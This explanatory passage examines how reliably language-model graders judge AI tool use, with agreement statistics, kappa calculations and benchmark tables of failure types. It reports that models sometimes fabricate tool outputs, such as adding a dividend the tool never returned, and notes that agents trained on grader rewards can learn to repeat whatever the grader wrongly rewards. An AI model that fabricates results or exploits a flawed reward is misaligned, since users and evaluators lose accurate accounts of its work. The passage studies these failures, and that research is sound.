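A useless grader can have high average alignment. A grader that gives full marks to every call differs from the program only where the program deducts marks, so its alignment equals the average score of the model it is grading. The table compares its alignment with that of the real graders on hard requests.

| Model that wrote the calls | Approving everything | Six graders, no reference | Six graders, with reference |
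|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |

Without a reference, the graders did no better on Llama 3.3 70B's calls than a grader that approved everything. On the same model's easy requests, approving everything would have scored 96.1%, higher than any of the six graders. The graders did do better than approving everything when they assessed GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B.

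Graders had instructions to give full marks unless they found a clear violation, which encouraged this leniency. When Verma and colleagues changed the default score to 0.5, alignment rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' calls and by no more than a point for the others. They conclude that difficulty is the main limit when graders assess capable models. But with the new prompt, alignment on Llama 3.3 70B's calls reached only 84.7%, still about what a grader would score by approving every call.

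Leniency also helps explain why alignment falls on harder requests. Models make more mistakes on them, so a grader that approves nearly everything is wrong more often, even if it grades the same way as before. It would be more informative to report the share of wrong calls a grader catches and the share of right calls it rejects.

### Valid routes that the reference leaves out

Comparing calls with a single reference can also penalise a good grader. In one hard request, a user asked whether a purchase of $184.73 was unusual. The reference checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combines the results. Llama 3.3 70B made the first two calls in the opposite order, which makes no difference because neither depends on the other. QwQ-32B gave full marks for order, but the program gave 0.33 because only the third call was in the expected position. This disagreement lowered QwQ-32B's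 measured alignment with the program, even though its judgement seems reasonable.

The formula for tool choice has the same weakness. Some workflows offer tools with nearly the same purpose, such as one that validates legal limits and another that assesses them. If the reference calls two tools and the model replaces one with an equivalent, the model scores 0.

A human reviewer checked the program's scores on 120 hard requests and agreed with 92.7% of all 480 scores and 92.5% of those for tool choice. The nine disagreements on tool choice involved equivalent tools or reasonable extra calls. Such valid alternatives seem too rare to explain most of the gap between the graders and the program. The sample was chosen to include many flawed answers, so the program may be wrong less often overall. However, the reviewer saw each score before judging it, which probably raised agreement, and no second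 person checked the same requests.

The researchers then replaced the 35 disputed scores with the reviewer's and recalculated each grader's alignment. GPT-OSS-120B came first with 79.4%, while QwQ-32B, which had led, fell from 82.9% to 74.3%. These figures are doubtful because changing 35 of 480 scores can move an average by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six graders fell by more than that, including Gemini, which fell by 10.2 points.

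### Agreement and chance

Verma and colleagues' graders agreed with each other more often without the reference than with it, 92.6% of the time against 79.1%, largely because without it they gave nearly everything full marks. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this kind of agreement. If $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes, then

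$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example, about factual support rather than tool choice, where raw agreement is especially misleading. Three models had to use tools that list folders and open files to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 collections of Python code. A simple rule counted an answer as supported if every file and function it named came from a file the model had opened. A grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also read the full record and judged whether the evidence supported every claim.

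The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 answers. The grader counted 6.4% of answers as supported and the rule counted 20.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.064 × 0.209 = 1.3% of answers and both would say no on 0.936 × 0.791 = 74.0%, so they would agree on about 75.4%. This gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09.$$

A grader that rejected every answer would have agreed with the rule on 79.1% of them, more than the real grader did.

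The same three percentages determine how the verdicts overlap. If both accept a share $a$ of the answers, both reject a share of $1 - 0.064 - 0.209 + a$. These two shares must add up to 0.776, so $a$ is about 2.5%. The other entries follow from $a$, with small rounding errors.

| | Rule: supported | Rule: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: supported | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Grader: not supported | 18.4% | 75.2% |

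About 60% of the answers the grader accepted failed the rule. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the grader treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient for acceptance.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The rule required the model to have opened the relevant file, while the grader's instructions allowed it to accept evidence from any tool result, including a folder listing. The rule also passed refusals, since an answer that names no file or function contains nothing to check. The low kappa shows that the two methods measured different things, but not which was more accurate.

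Agreement also varied widely between models, which the overall figure does not show. With the ordinary prompt, the rule and the grader both rejected almost all answers from the two larger models, so they agreed on at least 97.5% of them. They agreed on 53.9% of answers from the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

### Agreement with people

Graders have agreed with people much more closely in some comparisons. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged 100 runs in which agents used phone-style apps to carry out requests that included images. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority of the experts on 86% of the runs. This is only about eight points higher than in the Python test, but the verdicts were more evenly split between passes and failures. The experts passed 44% of runs and the grader 34%, so chance agreement was 52% and kappa was 0.71. The experts agreed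 with one another only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.78.

The grader passed two of the 56 runs that the experts failed, but it failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. Unlike the graders of the invented workflows, it was too strict, so success rates based on its verdicts are probably too low.

Model graders tend to agree more with human reviewers when they have a list of specific things to check. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents follow a user's preferences, a grader and human reviewers agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Their kappa was 0.82 on how many needless questions an agent had asked the user. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a grader that checked listed subgoals, but the paper counts cases that the human reviewers found ambiguous as agreement.

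Broader judgements are harder. *ParaAgent* (2026) trained an agent using a grader's verdicts as the reward. On 100 records, the grader matched human labels 89% of the time for answer quality, 83% for faithfulness to the evidence and 81% for usefulness. Errors matter more in such a grader than in one used for a one-off test, because training can teach the agent to repeat whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

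A checklist for tool choice would have to state whether the request needed a tool, which is usually unknown for live requests. A test designer can write tasks for which this is known in advance.

### Labelling how tool use fails

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) took this approach with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. The model has nine tools in each field. It needs a tool for 750 of the tasks, whose answers are specific values such as a share price. The other 250 test general knowledge, such as how an investment strategy works.

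When a task needs a tool, the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to have learned in training. For example, it might return a share price of $247.83 when a model would probably answer about $180 from its training data. If the model answers $180, it has not used the result. Each record gets one label, as in these invented examples.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
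| Correct use | Looks up the price and reports $247.83 |
| Skipped tool | Answers $180 without looking up the price |
| Ignored result | Looks up the price but answers $180 |
| Fabricated output | Reports $247.83 and adds a dividend that the tool did not return |
| Unnecessary call | Looks up a share price to explain what a share is |

On tasks that need no tool, a model can also receive a label for answering directly and correctly, or directly and wrongly.

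A program and two language-model graders label every record, and the majority label is used. The program checks whether the model made a call and whether the answer contains the returned value. It can miss a correct answer that words the value differently, and the graders are meant to recognise such answers. One grader, a Qwen3.5 model, follows a fixed series of questions, while the other, GLM-4.7, first looks for evidence in the record. If all three disagree, which happened in 1.5% of cases, the program's label is used. Both graders agreed against the program in 8.4% of cases. The average rate of correct use was 75.0% by majority vote and 71.1% by the program alone.

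Soni also checked whether the Qwen grader favoured Qwen models. It was about six points stricter than GLM-4.7 on both Qwen models and others, so it showed no sign of favouritism. However, this gap is larger than many of the differences between models.

The table shows nine of the 19 models. The first four columns of figures cover tasks that need a tool, and the last covers tasks that don't.

| Model | Correct use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Fabricated output | Unnecessary call |
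|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
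| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Skipping a tool call was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which more often called the tool and then ignored the result. Of the 19 models, only the two Llama models called tools on more than 2% of the tasks that needed no tool.

### What the labels add to a final score

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini used tools correctly almost equally often, but Qwen3.6-27B skipped more calls and almost never ignored a result, while GPT-5.4 Mini ignored results about eight times as often. A score for the final answer would count both failures as wrong answers. Better routing could fix only the skipped calls, because a model that ignores a result has already chosen the right route.

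The labels also show that Llama 3.1 70B both underused and overused tools. It skipped about a quarter of the calls it needed and made calls on more than three-quarters of the tasks that required none.

The near-zero rates of unnecessary calls probably make most models look better than they are. The finance prompt, for example, told models to answer directly when a question began with phrases such as "Explain X" or "what is X", and to call a tool for specific values. So the test measured how well models followed a stated rule more than how well they judged whether they needed a tool. By contrast, GPT-5 often made needless calls when Li and colleagues let it act freely.

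The label for skipped tools is also broader than its name suggests. The program assigned it when a model made no call, but the graders were also told to assign it when the model called a different tool from the expected one. Each field has nine tools, so some of these cases may be wrong choices or reasonable alternatives rather than failures to use a tool. Refusals also count as skipped tools.

These different definitions may explain why the three judges agreed on only 89% of labels for skipped tools, even though a call is easy to find in a record. They agreed on 95% of labels for unnecessary calls, but with a kappa of only 0.23, which Soni attributes to how rare those calls were. Across all 19 models, however, about 9% of the tasks that needed no tool led to a tool call, mostly because of the two Llama models. At that rate, 95% agreement between two judges would give a kappa of about 0.7.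 The published kappa may therefore be an average over models, most of which made almost no unnecessary calls. These figures compare the graders with each other and with the program, so they do not measure how often a person would agree with them.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) locates failures by altering one part of the process at a time: the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output or the conditions in which the tool runs. Across seven models, altering the output hurt performance most. Handling what a tool returns can therefore be a bigger weakness than choosing the tool, and a program can measure this without a language model as grader.

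The record can also show that a correct answer was not based on the evidence the developer wanted the model to use. In Elkoussy and Perez's test on Python code, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of the questions correctly with the ordinary prompt, but none of those answers met the requirement to open the relevant file. The model did not need the tool for those questions, so skipping it was not a mistake by that standard, but a developer who requires every answer to rest on the current code would count them all as failures.
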